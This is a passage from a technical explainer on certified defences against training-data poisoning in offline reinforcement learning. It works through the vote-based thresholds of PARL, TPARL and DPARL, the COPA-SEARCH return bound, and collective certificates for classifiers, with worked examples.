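The proof may use any learner, so one can take the algorithm that produced the original votes and add a rule that makes it follow the crude procedure whenever the data contain an extremely large reward. On the clean log, the modified algorithm trains the same subpolicies as before, with the same votes, but the attack still succeeds with nine episodes. Someone who knows only the votes cannot rule out that the learner contains such a rule, and so cannot safely certify more than 8 episodes.

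The bound is therefore tight over all possible learners, but it may be very loose for a particular real learner. Programs that learn Atari games usually clip every reward to lie between −1 and 1, which rules out the infinite reward. A single odd episode may also barely change a neural network trained on the roughly 2,400 Freeway episodes in one partition. If it took four forged episodes to capture one subpolicy, the attacker would need 36 episodes instead of nine, yet the certificate would still be 8. Raising it would require a proof that one, two or three episodes can never be enough to capture a subpolicy, whatever they contain. The vote count cannot provide that proof, which is hard to obtain for deep networks.

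The threshold is also pessimistic for accidental corruption, because accidental errors don't target particular partitions. If nine randomly chosen episodes were corrupted in the Freeway example, on average only five or six would fall in partitions that had voted to move forward, and some of the subpolicies trained on those partitions would probably still vote the same way.

### Certifying with data that may already be poisoned

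The derivation of the threshold compares two datasets and does not depend on either being clean. Levine and Feizi's proof for images likewise treats two training sets interchangeably until the last step. A hospital can therefore rely on a threshold computed from suspect records, provided that the true records differ from them by no more than that threshold.

An attacker who can change the votes can also change the threshold that the defender calculates, and might try to make a corrupted decision look safe. Suppose that with true records, 27 of a hospital's 50 subpolicies would vote to give vasopressin to a certain patient and 23 would vote to withhold it. An attacker adds ten false stays and switches ten votes, so the count becomes 17 to give and 33 to withhold. If withholding comes first in the tie-breaking order, the hospital calculates a threshold of $(33 - 17)/2 = 8$, which looks fairly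 reassuring even though the action is wrong.

The theorem still holds, because the attack had size 10 and the threshold is only 8. Any attack that changes the action must leave a threshold smaller than the attack's size. If an attack of size $K$ left a threshold of $K$ or more, the theorem applied to the poisoned log would imply that the clean log gives the same action, so the attack would not have changed it.

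To benefit from this, the hospital needs a limit on the number of false records, which could come from an audit or a check on who could write to the database. The hospital can't get this limit from the votes, because a 33 to 17 split may result from honest disagreement as easily as from tampering. With a limit, it could compute the threshold for each patient as the case arises and refer the decision to a doctor whenever the threshold is below the limit. Any decision that passes this check is the one the true records would have produced, though it may still be a bad decision if those records are misleading.

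### From single actions to a whole episode

The guarantees for different states hold simultaneously. Each covers every poisoned dataset within its threshold, so a poisoning attack of size 5 leaves the action unchanged in every state with a threshold of 5 or more. An attacker may not be able to change the actions in all the weaker states with a single poisoned dataset, because each state may require false episodes in different partitions.

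In a deterministic environment, the poisoned policy follows the same path as the clean one at least until it reaches a state whose threshold is smaller than the poisoning size. A whole episode is therefore guaranteed only up to the smallest threshold along it.

In an example from Wu and colleagues, six subpolicies agree almost completely for seven steps and split three to three on the eighth. With the simple vote, the thresholds are 3, 3, 3, 2, 3, 2, 2 and 0, an average of 2.25. The first seven actions are safe against two added episodes, but the complete episode is not safe against even one, because the last threshold is 0 and the higher ones before it cannot make up for that.

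Longer episodes make this worse because each step is another chance of a close vote. If one state in a hundred had a threshold of 0, a 1,000-step episode would contain about ten of them. If the environment is partly random, the measured path also covers only the events that occurred in that run. Different traffic on the road would lead to different states, and one of them could have a lower threshold than any the defender has seen.

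## 2022: Voting over several time steps

The lowest threshold in an episode limits the guarantee for the whole episode, so the most useful change to the vote would strengthen the weakest states. Wu and colleagues try to do this by counting the votes from the last few states as well as the current one. Temporal Partition Aggregation (TPARL) uses a fixed number of past steps, while Dynamic Temporal Partition Aggregation (DPARL) selects the number at each step. Both use the same subpolicies as PARL, so a defender can switch between the three rules without retraining.

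### States where the vote is close

Wu and colleagues call the weak points of an episode *bottleneck states* and describe them in two ways. First, they are important states that are much more vulnerable to poisoning than the rest. In Pong, a video game version of table tennis, a single bad move as the ball reaches the paddle can lose the point. Second, they are states where the subpolicies disagree although the best action is the same as in the preceding states. Such a state may lie close to the boundary between situations that call for different actions, so small differences in training can change which action a subpolicy chooses. Poisoning can cause the disagreement, but bottlenecks also occur with clean data because some states are hard.

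States with close votes are not necessarily the states where the choice of action matters. Subpolicies may split because the choice hardly matters, or agree firmly in a state where a mistake would be fatal. Counting votes over time can only help with close votes, so how much it protects the return depends on whether those votes occur in states that matter.

The method relies on *temporal continuity*, the assumption that good actions are usually similar from one step to the next. If that holds, votes from recent steps are evidence about the current action, and strong agreement in those steps can outweigh disagreement in the current one.

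### A fixed window

TPARL has a window size $W$, which the defender sets in advance. At step $t$ it adds up each action's votes over the last $W$ states,

$$n_a(s_{t-W+1:t}) = \sum_{j=0}^{W-1} n_a(s_{t-j}),$$

and takes the action with the highest total, breaking ties in the usual fixed order. In the first few steps of an episode there are fewer than $W$ states to count, so the actual window is $w = \min(W, t+1)$.

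The poisoning happens before training, so a poisoned subpolicy may have voted badly at every step in the window, including the earlier ones. Although a longer window gives the winning action a bigger lead, it also lets each poisoned subpolicy change more votes.

To find the threshold, let $a$ be the winning action and $a'$ a rival. Suppose subpolicy $i$ votes for $a$ at $c_i(a)$ of the $w$ steps and for $a'$ at $c_i(a')$ of them. It contributes $c_i(a) - c_i(a')$ to the lead of $a$ over $a'$. If the attacker captures it, the worst it can do is vote for $a'$ every time, which makes its contribution $-w$. Capturing it therefore shrinks the lead by at most

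$$h_i = c_i(a) - c_i(a') + w.$$

This is $2w$ for a subpolicy that always voted for $a$, and 0 for one that always voted for $a'$ and so has no further harm to do. An attacker who can capture only a few subpolicies does best to take those with the largest values. Sort the values from largest to smallest, written $h^{(1)} \ge h^{(2)} \ge \dots$, and add them up until they exceed the lead. With the usual allowance for ties, the lead is

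$$\delta = \sum_{i} \left(c_i(a) - c_i(a')\right) - \mathbf{1}[a' < a],$$

and the threshold is the largest number of captures that the lead can absorb, taken for the most dangerous rival:

$$\bar K_t = \min_{a' \neq a} \max\left\{p : \sum_{i=1}^{p} h^{(i)} \le \delta\right\}.$$

Both $\delta$ and the sorted values depend on the rival, so the calculation has to run once for each.

The previous section's example with six subpolicies shows the effect. The subpolicies choose between actions 1 and 2, with ties going to action 1, and they split three to three in the eighth state, $s_7$. Wu and colleagues use a window of seven states, $s_1$ to $s_7$.

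| Subpolicy | Votes in $s_0$ to $s_7$ | Votes for 1 in window | Votes for 2 in window | Largest loss if captured, $h_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$ | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 7 | 0 | 14 |
| $\pi_1$ | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 7 | 0 | 14 |
| $\pi_2$ | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 7 | 0 | 14 |
| $\pi_3$ | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 2 | 6 | 1 | 12 |
| $\pi_4$ | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 2 | 6 | 1 | 12 |
| $\pi_5$ | 1 1 1 2 1 2 2 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

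Action 1 leads by 36 votes to 6, a margin of 30. Two captures can reduce the margin by 28, leaving action 1 ahead by 22 to 20. A third raises the possible reduction to 42, which is more than 30, so the threshold is 2, compared with 0 under PARL.

The same calculation for the earlier steps shows where the extra strength comes from:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
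| Votes for 1 and 2 | 6–0 | 6–0 | 6–0 | 5–1 | 6–0 | 5–1 | 5–1 | 3–3 |
| PARL threshold | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| TPARL threshold, $W=7$ | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Voting over a window evens out the thresholds of neighbouring states. The threshold at $s_7$ rises from 0 to 2, while the one at $s_4$ falls from 3 to 2 because the dissenting vote in $s_3$ still counts one step later. The average threshold rises only slightly, from 2.25 to 2.375. The minimum rises from 0 to 2, so in a deterministic environment all eight actions are now safe against two added episodes.

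Liu and colleagues, whose method uses noise instead of partitions, compared it only with PARL because they considered the action-level robustness reported for COPA's variants "effectively interchangeable". That may be reasonable for comparing averages, but it would miss an improvement like the one in this example, which is almost entirely in the weakest state.

With a window, the threshold still cannot exceed half the number of partitions. If all $u$ subpolicies agree throughout, the lead is $uw$ and each capture reduces it by $2w$, so at most $u/2$ captures are tolerable. The threshold also depends on the window's length. In the example, $s_7$ has a threshold of 1 for any window from two to five states, and reaches 2 only with six. Wu and colleagues used windows of two to four states in their experiments.

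### Counting each subpolicy's damage exactly

Assuming that every captured subpolicy shrinks the lead by the full $2w$ would give a simpler certificate. The threshold would then be the lead divided by $2w$, rounded down. In the example above, this gives $30/14$, which rounds down to the correct answer of 2, but in other cases this certificate can be too pessimistic.

Wu and colleagues show this with three subpolicies and a window of five states. All three vote for action 1 in the first four states and for action 2 in the fifth. Action 1 wins by 12 votes to 3, a lead of 9. The simple bound is $9/10$, which rounds down to 0, so it does not guarantee that the action would stay the same after one capture. But each subpolicy has already voted for action 2 once, so capturing it shrinks the lead by only $4 - 1 + 5 = 8$. After one capture, action 1 still wins by 8 to 7, and the exact threshold is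 1.

The exact threshold is tight in the same sense as PARL's, and Wu and colleagues prove this with a similar attack of size $\bar K_t + 1$. The attacker now targets the partitions whose subpolicies have the largest values of $h_i$, and each forged episode passes through every state in the window instead of only the current one. Each episode contains $w$ transitions but is a single trajectory, so it adds only 1 to the poisoning size.

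This worst case is harder for an attacker to achieve than the one for PARL, because a forged record that changes a subpolicy's action in the current state may not change its votes in earlier states. The certificate must still cover the case where all of these votes change, because some possible learner would behave that way.

### Choosing the window at each step

A fixed window requires the defender to know in advance how long good actions last, and a single length may not suit every state. DPARL considers every window from one state up to a maximum, $W_{\max}$, and uses the one in which the subpolicies agree most. To compare windows of different lengths, it divides the margin by the number of states:

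$$\Delta_t^W = \frac{n_{(1)}^W - n_{(2)}^W}{W},$$

where $n_{(1)}^W$ and $n_{(2)}^W$ are the vote totals of the winner and the runner-up over the last $W$ states. Without the division, longer windows would have an advantage simply because they contain more votes. DPARL picks the window with the largest average margin and takes the action that wins there.

In the six-subpolicy example with a maximum of eight states, the average margin at $s_7$ grows steadily with window length, from 0 for one state to 4.5 for all eight, so DPARL uses all eight. A fixed window of that length would tolerate two captured subpolicies, but DPARL tolerates only one. The table shows what happens when the attacker captures $\pi_0$ and then $\pi_1$ and makes them always vote for action 2.

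| Subpolicies captured | Average margin, $s_7$ only | Average margin, all eight states | Window used | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (tie) | 4.5 for action 1 | 8 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 for action 2 | 2.5 for action 1 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 for action 2 | 0.5 for action 1 | 1 | 2 |

With two captures, action 1 still leads by 26 votes to 22 over the eight states, but the five-to-one vote in $s_7$ now has the largest average margin, so DPARL switches to a window of one state and takes action 2. The attacker can therefore change the action by changing which window DPARL chooses, without overturning the vote in the original window.

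The certificate has to cover both ways an attack can change DPARL's action. If DPARL keeps its original window $W'$, the attack must overturn the vote inside that window, and the TPARL threshold for $W'$ gives the number of captures this takes. Otherwise, another window $W^*$ with a different winning action must overtake $W'$ in average margin. Wu and colleagues multiply both average margins by $W'W^*$ to remove the fractions. They then calculate how much each capture could narrow the gap, sort these amounts and add them up as before. DPARL's certified threshold is the smallest of the results for $W'$ and every such $W^*$.

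For the switch from eight states to one, the rival's side of the comparison is $8 \times 0 = 0$ and the original side is $1 \times 36 = 36$. Capturing a subpolicy that always voted for action 1 shifts the margin by two votes in $s_7$, which has a weight of eight, and by 16 votes over the whole window, which has a weight of one. Each capture therefore reduces the gap by $8 \times 2 + 16 = 32$. The certificate is 1 because one capture leaves a gap of 4 and a second would more than close it.

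This certificate is sound, meaning it never overstates robustness, but it is not tight. The proof measures a rival window's margin against the action that was runner-up there before the attack, although a different action may be runner-up afterwards. It also compares each rival window only with the original one, even though a successful rival would have to beat all the other windows too. Both steps can make an attack look easier than it is. Wu and colleagues leave a tighter certificate for DPARL as an open problem.

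Certifying the temporal rules takes little computation too. With $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, the work for TPARL grows in proportion to $|\mathcal{A}|u(W + \log u)$ per step, where the logarithm comes from sorting the subpolicies. Keeping running totals from step to step reduces this to $|\mathcal{A}|u\log u$. DPARL has to compare pairs of windows and pairs of rival actions, so its work grows with $W_{\max}^2|\mathcal{A}|^2u + W_{\max}|\mathcal{A}|^2u\log u$. For Freeway's three actions and 50 subpolicies, that comes to something like 1,400 elementary operations per step for TPARL with a window of four, and 24,000 for DPARL with a maximum of five. (Constant factors would change both figures.)

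Running the subpolicies probably takes the larger share of the computing time. Wu and colleagues found that an episode of Freeway took 79 seconds under DPARL with 50 subpolicies, compared with 2.5 seconds for a single ordinary policy. In Breakout, the times were 108 and 2 seconds. DPARL usually chose short windows, averaging between two and three states out of a maximum of five.

### A steadier policy or a slower one

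Each certificate compares a rule's action with what the same rule would have done without the poisoning. Changing the rule changes the policy, so a higher threshold under TPARL may apply to a different, and possibly worse, action than PARL would have taken. In the fifth state of the three-subpolicy example, all three subpolicies vote for action 2, and PARL would take it, with a threshold of 1. TPARL takes action 1, also with a threshold of 1, although no subpolicy votes for it in that state.

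Suppose 50 subpolicies control a car, and all of them have voted to drive on at each of the last four time steps. A pedestrian then walks into the road, and 40 of the 50 vote to brake. Ties go to braking, and both temporal rules look back over at most five states.

| Rule | Votes or average margin that decides | Action | Certified threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARL | 40 to brake, 10 to drive on | Brake | 15 |
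| TPARL, $W=5$ | 40 to brake, 210 to drive on | Drive on | 18 |
| DPARL, $W_{\max}=5$ | 30 for braking now, 34 for driving on over five states | Drive on | 0 |

Over the five states, TPARL counts 40 votes to brake and 210 to drive on, so it drives on, and its certificate is larger than PARL's for braking. DPARL does better when agreement is stronger, and would brake if 42 or more subpolicies voted to brake in the same state. With 40 votes it still drives on, though its threshold of 0 at least shows that the decision is fragile.

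When the current votes differ from earlier ones, the subpolicies may be making errors in an unchanged situation, which temporal voting is meant to correct, or they may be reacting correctly to a new situation, in which case temporal voting does harm. Vote counts alone are not enough to distinguish the two cases.

In the Highway driving simulator, voting over several time steps made policies change their actions less often. With 50 subpolicies trained by DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PARL changed its action at 56 per cent of steps, DPARL at 40 per cent and TPARL with a window of four at 26 per cent. Wu and colleagues write that TPARL is "explicitly forced to take stable actions", and they connect this with its lower rewards in Highway, even without an attack.

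Work on control and robotics has found similar drawbacks. *Control Frequency Adaptation via Action Persistence in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studies policies that hold each action for several steps. Holding actions longer lowers the best achievable performance by an amount that depends on how fast the environment changes in response to the actions. TPARL can choose a new action at every step, but its old votes can delay a change of action in much the same way.

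Some robots also blend older predictions with newer ones. *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (2026) reports that giving older predictions more weight makes a robot's motion smoother "at the cost of some lag", and *Temporal Action Selection for Action Chunking* (2025) describes a trade-off between reacting quickly and deciding consistently. Those robots have an advantage over TPARL because their older predictions were forecasts of what to do at the present moment, whereas TPARL's older votes were about what to do in earlier states.

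Wu and colleagues say they designed temporal voting for tasks with temporal continuity. They consider Freeway such a task because the player moves forward at most steps and stops only for traffic. They do not consider Breakout and Highway such tasks because both require frequent changes of action. This is a fair limit on the method's scope, and temporal voting did not generally lower scores in Freeway. But even in Freeway, the right action changes when a car is coming.

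The earlier research they cite for temporal continuity gives only indirect support. In *Reinforcement Learning on Slow Features of High-Dimensional Input Streams* (2010), Legenstein, Wilbert and Wiskott trained a simulated fish to swim to a target using image features that change slowly, such as the positions of objects. But slowly changing features do not imply slowly changing actions. In Breakout, the ball moves smoothly across the screen, yet the paddle may have to reverse from one frame to the next. Legenstein and colleagues also compute their features from the current image alone, and stress that the trained system "works fast, not slowly". TPARL is slow because it gets its stability by averaging over past time steps.

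The certificates remain valid when temporal continuity fails, because the proofs don't depend on it. The policy performs worse, though, and the thresholds don't measure this loss. A defender with a simulator can run all three rules and compare their returns, but a hospital cannot safely run that experiment on patients. If its policy used a four-hour window and every subpolicy switched from withholding vasopressin to giving it, the drug would start one or two hours late, depending on which action wins ties.

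## 2022: Lower bounds on return by searching possible episodes

The thresholds for single actions cover only the states that the clean policy visits. A bound on the return must also cover the states that a poisoned policy might visit. Wu and colleagues' method, COPA-SEARCH, computes which actions an attacker could force in each state, follows all of them through the environment, and reports the lowest return it finds. It assumes a fixed starting state and a deterministic environment, so the same sequence of actions always produces the same episode.

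### Leaving the clean path

For example, a delivery robot might earn one point per parcel. At each junction, nine subpolicies use the simple PARL vote to decide whether it turns left or right.

| Place | Votes for left and right | Threshold | Turning left | Turning right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction 1 | 7–2 | 2 | Delivers a parcel, goes to junction 2 | Goes to the alley |
| Junction 2 | 8–1 | 3 | Delivers a parcel, goes to junction 3 | Ends the episode |
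| Junction 3 | 6–3 | 1 | Delivers a parcel, ends the episode | Ends the episode |
| Alley | 5–4 | 0 | Delivers a parcel, ends the episode | Ends the episode |

The clean policy turns left three times, earns 3 points and never enters the alley. A poisoning size of 3 can leave the robot with no points. It exceeds the threshold at junction 1, so the robot can turn right into the alley, where the threshold is 0 and a second right turn leaves it with nothing. The three thresholds from the clean run would wrongly suggest that the robot could lose only two parcels, because a poisoning size of 3 exceeds the thresholds at junctions 1 and 3 but not the high threshold at junction 2. After turning into the alley, the robot never reaches junction 2.

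### Growing a tree of episodes

COPA-SEARCH arranges the possible episodes as a tree. The root is the starting state, each branch is an action, and each path from the root to a leaf is a complete episode.

The search begins at a poisoning size of 0, where only the clean episode is possible. It runs that episode and records the return. At each state along the way, it finds the smallest poisoning size that would make another action possible. It puts that action in a queue, along with the states visited and the reward collected so far. The queue is sorted by poisoning size, so the actions that require the least poisoning come first.

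The search then takes the first entry from the queue, raises the poisoning size to match, and follows the new action. In each state it reaches, it branches on all the actions that are possible at the current size and queues those that would need a larger size. Once it has followed every branch possible at that size, the lowest return among the leaves is the lower bound on return for that size. For the robot, the search goes as follows.

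| Poisoning size | Newly possible action | Returns of the new episodes | Return bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (clean run) | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | None | None | 3 |
| 2 | Right at junction 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | Right at junction 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 |

At a poisoning size of 4, a right turn at junction 2 becomes possible too. The robot already has one point by then, and no later reward is negative, so the search skips this branch because it cannot end below the current minimum of 0. This pruning can save a lot of computation, but it is valid only when rewards are never negative. The user can also stop the search early and keep the bounds for every poisoning size it has finished.

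(The published pseudocode stores the bound for a given size just before exploring the action that becomes possible at that size. Taken literally, this would give the robot a bound of 3 at a poisoning size of 2, which is too high. The order described here follows the paper's prose.)

The tree search comes from *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. *CROP* concerns an attacker who distorts what the policy observes while it is running, rather than its training data. Its search queue is ordered by the size of the distortion. The CROP guarantee holds only with high probability, because the method estimates the policy's preferences from random samples, whereas the COPA-SEARCH bound holds with certainty.

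### Which actions an attacker can force

The search depends on the *possible action set* at each state, which contains every action the aggregated policy could take after any poisoning of size $K$ or less. The set may also contain extra actions, which can only make the return bound lower than necessary, but the bound could be false if the set left out an action that an attacker could force.

With two actions, the threshold is enough to determine the set. With three or more, an attacker who wants a particular action has to beat several rivals at once. For PARL, Wu and colleagues prove that the following set is valid:

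$$A(K) = \left\{a : \sum_{a' \neq a} \max\left\{n_{a'}(s_t) - n_a(s_t) - K + \mathbf{1}[a' < a],\ 0\right\} \le K\right\}.$$

To force action $a$, the attacker switches the votes of $K$ subpolicies from other actions to $a$, which raises $a$'s total to $n_a(s_t) + K$. Any other action that would still win against this total must lose votes, and each term of the sum is the number of votes one such action must lose. Each switched subpolicy takes one vote from one other action, so the attack can work only if the sum is at most $K$.

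In an example from the paper, three actions have 10, 9 and 1 votes, ties go to the lower-numbered action, and the poisoning size is 5. Action 3 can reach at most 6 votes, so for it to win, actions 1 and 2 would each have to fall to 5. The attacker would have to remove five votes from action 1 and four from action 2, but can remove only five in total. The possible actions are therefore 1 and 2.

Action 3 becomes possible only at a poisoning size of 7. A simpler test that compared each action only with the leader would wrongly count it as possible at size 5, because action 3 trails action 1 by nine votes and five switches from action 1 to action 3 would change the gap by ten. Those switches would leave the votes at 5, 9 and 6, so action 2 would win. A search using this test would explore episodes that no attack of size 5 could cause, and might return a bound that is too low.

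The PARL set is tight because, for every action in it, Wu and colleagues construct a learning algorithm and a poisoned dataset of the allowed size that make the policy take that action. They use the same kind of forged episodes as in their proof that the thresholds are tight.

### Why temporal voting makes the exact set hard to compute

Under TPARL, each subpolicy votes once for every state in the window. A subpolicy may vote for different actions in different states, so an attacker who controls it can take votes from several rivals of the attacker's chosen action at once. Finding the best attack therefore requires choosing a group of subpolicies whose combined lost votes lower every rival's total enough for the chosen action to win.

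Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by checking each rival separately. They count action $a$ as possible if, for every rival $a'$, the $K$ most damaging captures would overturn the lead of $a'$ over $a$. In the notation used for TPARL's thresholds, with $a'$ now in the leading role, the set is

$$A(K) = \left\{a : \sum_{i=1}^{K} h^{(i)}_{a',a} > \delta_{a',a} \ \text{ for every } a' \neq a\right\}.$$

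The test may use one group of captures against the first rival and a different group against the second, although a real attacker must choose a single group. The test can therefore include actions that no attack could force. The resulting return bound is still valid, but it may be too low.

Finding the smallest valid set requires knowing whether one group of $K$ captures can beat all the rivals together. Wu and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm stays fast on every case as the problem grows. Their proof shows that a fast algorithm for it would also give a fast way to solve *set cover*, another NP-complete problem. Set cover asks whether some $K$ sets from a given collection together contain every element. For instance, a company might ask whether two depots can serve all of its towns.

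The proof turns each element into a rival action, and each set into a subpolicy that votes at least once for every element in that set. Additional subpolicies bring each rival up to exactly the number of votes the attacker's chosen action would get from $K$ captures. The rivals win ties, so the attacker must take at least one vote from each. Capturing an additional subpolicy gives no advantage, because it voted for only one rival. The attack therefore succeeds only if the captured subpolicies cover all the elements.

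Suppose the attacker can capture two subpolicies and has to take a vote from each of four rivals. Subpolicy P voted for rivals 1 and 2, Q for 2 and 3, and R for 3 and 4. Capturing P and R takes a vote from all four, but capturing P and Q takes none from rival 4. The number of combinations to check grows very quickly with the number of subpolicies and captures. PARL avoids this problem because each subpolicy has only one vote per state, so the losses of different rivals never overlap.

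The result matters less for games with few actions. In the proof, the number of actions and the window length grow with the set-cover problem. Freeway has only three actions, so any chosen action has two rivals. A program could keep a table of the pairs of losses possible with each number of captures, adding subpolicies one at a time. With windows of a few states, the losses are small whole numbers, so the table stays manageable. A defender could therefore compute the exact set for Freeway.

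Wu and colleagues also take the result as a sign of TPARL's robustness, since it makes the best attack towards a chosen action hard to find. This seems like weak protection, because a problem that is hard in the worst case can be easy in the case an attacker faces, and it is still easy to plan an attack that changes the action to any other one. The certificate must also hold against an attacker with unlimited computing power, so in practice the difficulty falls on the defender, who has to settle for a larger set.

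For DPARL, the set contains the clean action, the actions that could win in the window DPARL originally chose, and the actions that could win if the attack made it choose another window. Nobody has settled whether an efficient algorithm can find the smallest valid set. The set COPA-SEARCH uses relies on the same pessimistic comparisons between windows as DPARL's thresholds, which may lower the return bound further.

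### One attack has to explain every changed action

Wu and colleagues describe the PARL return bound as tight and cite the proof about its action sets, but that proof covers only one state at a time. The attacker poisons the dataset once, before the episode begins, so the same poisoned subpolicies have to cause every changed action in the episode. COPA-SEARCH instead lets the attacker choose a new group of $K$ subpolicies in every state.

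The following example, which is not from the paper, shows that this can make the bound too low. A policy with three subpolicies passes through the same three states whatever it does. Each state has two actions, one right and one wrong. The policy starts with 3 points and loses one for each wrong action.

| State | Subpolicies voting for the right action | Subpolicy voting for the wrong action | Action after capturing 1 | Action after capturing 2 | Action after capturing 3 |
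|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 and 2 | 3 | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Second | 2 and 3 | 1 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Third | 1 and 3 | 2 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

At a poisoning size of 1, the attacker can capture one subpolicy. The vote is two to one in each of the three states, so one capture can reverse any of these votes, and both actions are possible in every state. COPA-SEARCH therefore finds an episode with three wrong actions and certifies a return of 0. But no single capture can cause that episode. Capturing subpolicy 1 changes the first and third actions but not the second, where subpolicies 2 and 3 still outvote it. Capturing either of the other subpolicies also changes exactly two actions. The true worst return is therefore 1, so the return bound is not tight, even though the action set is tight in every state.

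Treating each state on its own comes from CROP, where it fits the attacker Wu and colleagues assume. That attacker can apply a new distortion at every step, up to the full allowed size, so a change at one step doesn't limit the change at the next. Poisoning is different because the attacker's choice of subpolicies holds for the whole episode.

The gap can be much larger than in the three-state example. Suppose 49 subpolicies split 29 to 20 in favour of the right action in every state, and the poisoning size is 5. Five switches make the vote 24 to 25, so COPA-SEARCH treats every action as changeable. But a given group of five can reverse a vote only if all five were on the winning side. If every possible group of 29 formed the majority equally often, any five captures would change only

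$$\binom{29}{5} \Big/ \binom{49}{5} \approx 6\%$$

of the actions. At the other extreme, the same 29 subpolicies might win every vote. Capturing five of them would then change every action, and the bound would be exact. How loose the bound is therefore depends on whether the same subpolicies tend to vote together throughout an episode, which the thresholds alone cannot show.

### Collective certificates for classifiers

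The problem with the return bound also arises when a voting classifier labels many images. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, observe that earlier work counted the images whose individual certificates were large enough. That count is a valid lower limit on how many labels stay the same, but it can be too low because an attacker must use one poisoned dataset against all the images.

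Their *collective certificate* instead finds the largest number of labels that a single attack could change. For disjoint partitions, let $z_i$ be 1 if the attacker captures classifier $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $c_j$ be the original label of test image $x_j$. The attacker's problem is to choose at most $K$ classifiers so as to change as many labels as possible:

$$\max_{z \in \{0,1\}^u} \ \sum_{j} \mathbf{1}\left[n_{c_j}(x_j; z) < \max_{c \neq c_j}\left(n_c(x_j; z) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}[c < c_j]\right)\right] \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_{i} z_i \le K.$$

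Here $n_{c_j}(x_j; z)$ is the number of votes the original label keeps without the captured classifiers, and $n_c(x_j; z)$ is the number a rival would have if all the captured classifiers voted for it. The half vote breaks ties. Subtracting the maximum from the number of test images gives the number of labels guaranteed not to change. If the three states in the example above were three images, the individual certificates would guarantee none of the labels at a poisoning size of 1, while the collective certificate would guarantee one.

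Chen and colleagues measured the difference between individual and collective certificates on 10,000 test cases from each of several datasets. On an electricity price dataset, with 20 disjoint partitions and a poisoning size of 1, individual certificates allowed for 142 changed predictions and the collective certificate for 85, a reduction of 40 per cent. On a bank telemarketing dataset, with 20 partitions and a poisoning size of 5, they allowed for 5,314 and 5,070, a reduction of less than 5 per cent. The gap generally narrowed as the attack grew. They attribute this to the rapidly growing number of ways to choose an attack, which makes it more likely that one of them breaks most of the breakable predictions.

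The exact calculation can be slow. Chen and colleagues call it NP-hard, although their proof shows only that it can be written as an integer program, which is also true of many easy problems. When it takes too long, they divide the test cases into groups, find the worst attack on each group separately, and add up the damage. Larger groups give a better certificate but take more work. With groups of one, this is the same as counting individual certificates. COPA-SEARCH likewise works out the attacker's options one state at a time.

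A collective certificate cannot replace the search, because its test cases are fixed, whereas a policy's actions determine which states it meets. But the search could borrow the collective approach by discarding any episode whose changed actions cannot all be explained by one group of $K$ captures. In the three-state example, this would remove the episode with three wrong actions and raise the bound from 0 to 1, the true worst return. Checking partway through each episode would also cut off impossible branches early, but each check would add computation.

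### What the search requires

COPA-SEARCH needs an environment in which it can try any action from any state it reaches. Video game emulators and driving simulators can allow this because a program can save a state, try one action, and then return to try another. Doctors cannot return a patient to an earlier state to try a different treatment. A hospital could search a simulator built from its records, but the bound would then hold only for the simulator. If those records were poisoned too, the bound could be wrong for real patients.

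The vote requires a list of discrete actions, which also has to be short because every possible action adds a branch. If two actions are possible at each of 20 steps in an episode and no branches meet again, there are about a million episodes to explore, and with 40 such steps there are about a trillion.

Under PARL, what follows a state depends only on that state, so if two branches of the search reach the same state, it needs to be explored only once. Under TPARL and DPARL, recent votes also affect the next action, so the search can avoid repeating work only if the branches' recent states match as well.

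Wu and colleagues give the running time as proportional to

$$H\,|\mathcal{S}_{\text{explored}}|\left(\log|\mathcal{S}_{\text{explored}}| + |\mathcal{A}|\,T\right),$$

where $H$ is the horizon, $|\mathcal{S}_{\text{explored}}|$ is the number of states explored, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, and $T$ is the time needed to certify one action. The number of states is the main obstacle. In the worst case, it grows exponentially with the number of values that describe a state. They suggest that exploring all possible states may be unavoidable for a guarantee that holds with certainty and assumes nothing about the environment.

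They therefore computed return bounds only for short episodes: 400 steps of Freeway, 75 of Breakout and the full 30 of Highway. Atari games can last for tens of thousands of steps. A bound for the first 75 steps of Breakout does not cover the rest of the game, when the ball may be harder to return.

The search also assumes a deterministic environment. For random environments, Wu and colleagues propose repeating each action from the same state many times to find the likely next states. The search would then branch on those states as well as on the possible actions, and the bound would hold with high probability instead of certainty. They describe this as a possible extension and did not test it.

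The proposal leaves open how to handle chance. The return bound is supposed to limit the average return, but the minimum over all leaves would combine the attacker's worst choices with the worst luck in every episode. That would still be a valid limit if the search found every outcome, but it could be far below the average. A better bound would take the minimum over the actions an attacker could force and average over chance events, which requires estimates of their probabilities. It would also have to allow for rare outcomes that the samples missed. (A method from 2025 bounds the expected return in random environments by adding noise during training.)

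### Who needs a return bound

Anyone who can run COPA-SEARCH can also run the trained policy in the same environment. A company that has already trained a policy on suspect data can therefore run it for one episode in the simulator and measure the return. If the environment is deterministic and the start is fixed, this measurement is exact, so a lower bound adds no information about that policy's return.

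The return bound is useful earlier, while the data are still trustworthy. Suppose a company has carefully checked a set of driving episodes and plans to send them to a contractor who will train the final policy. The company could first train its own subpolicies and compute the bound. If the bound stays high up to a poisoning size of 10, someone who forges ten episodes in the contractor's copy can do only limited damage to the return in the simulator. If the bound falls to zero at a poisoning size of 1, the company has a reason to protect the copy better, use more partitions or choose a different learning algorithm. It can make these comparisons without guessing which attack to simulate.

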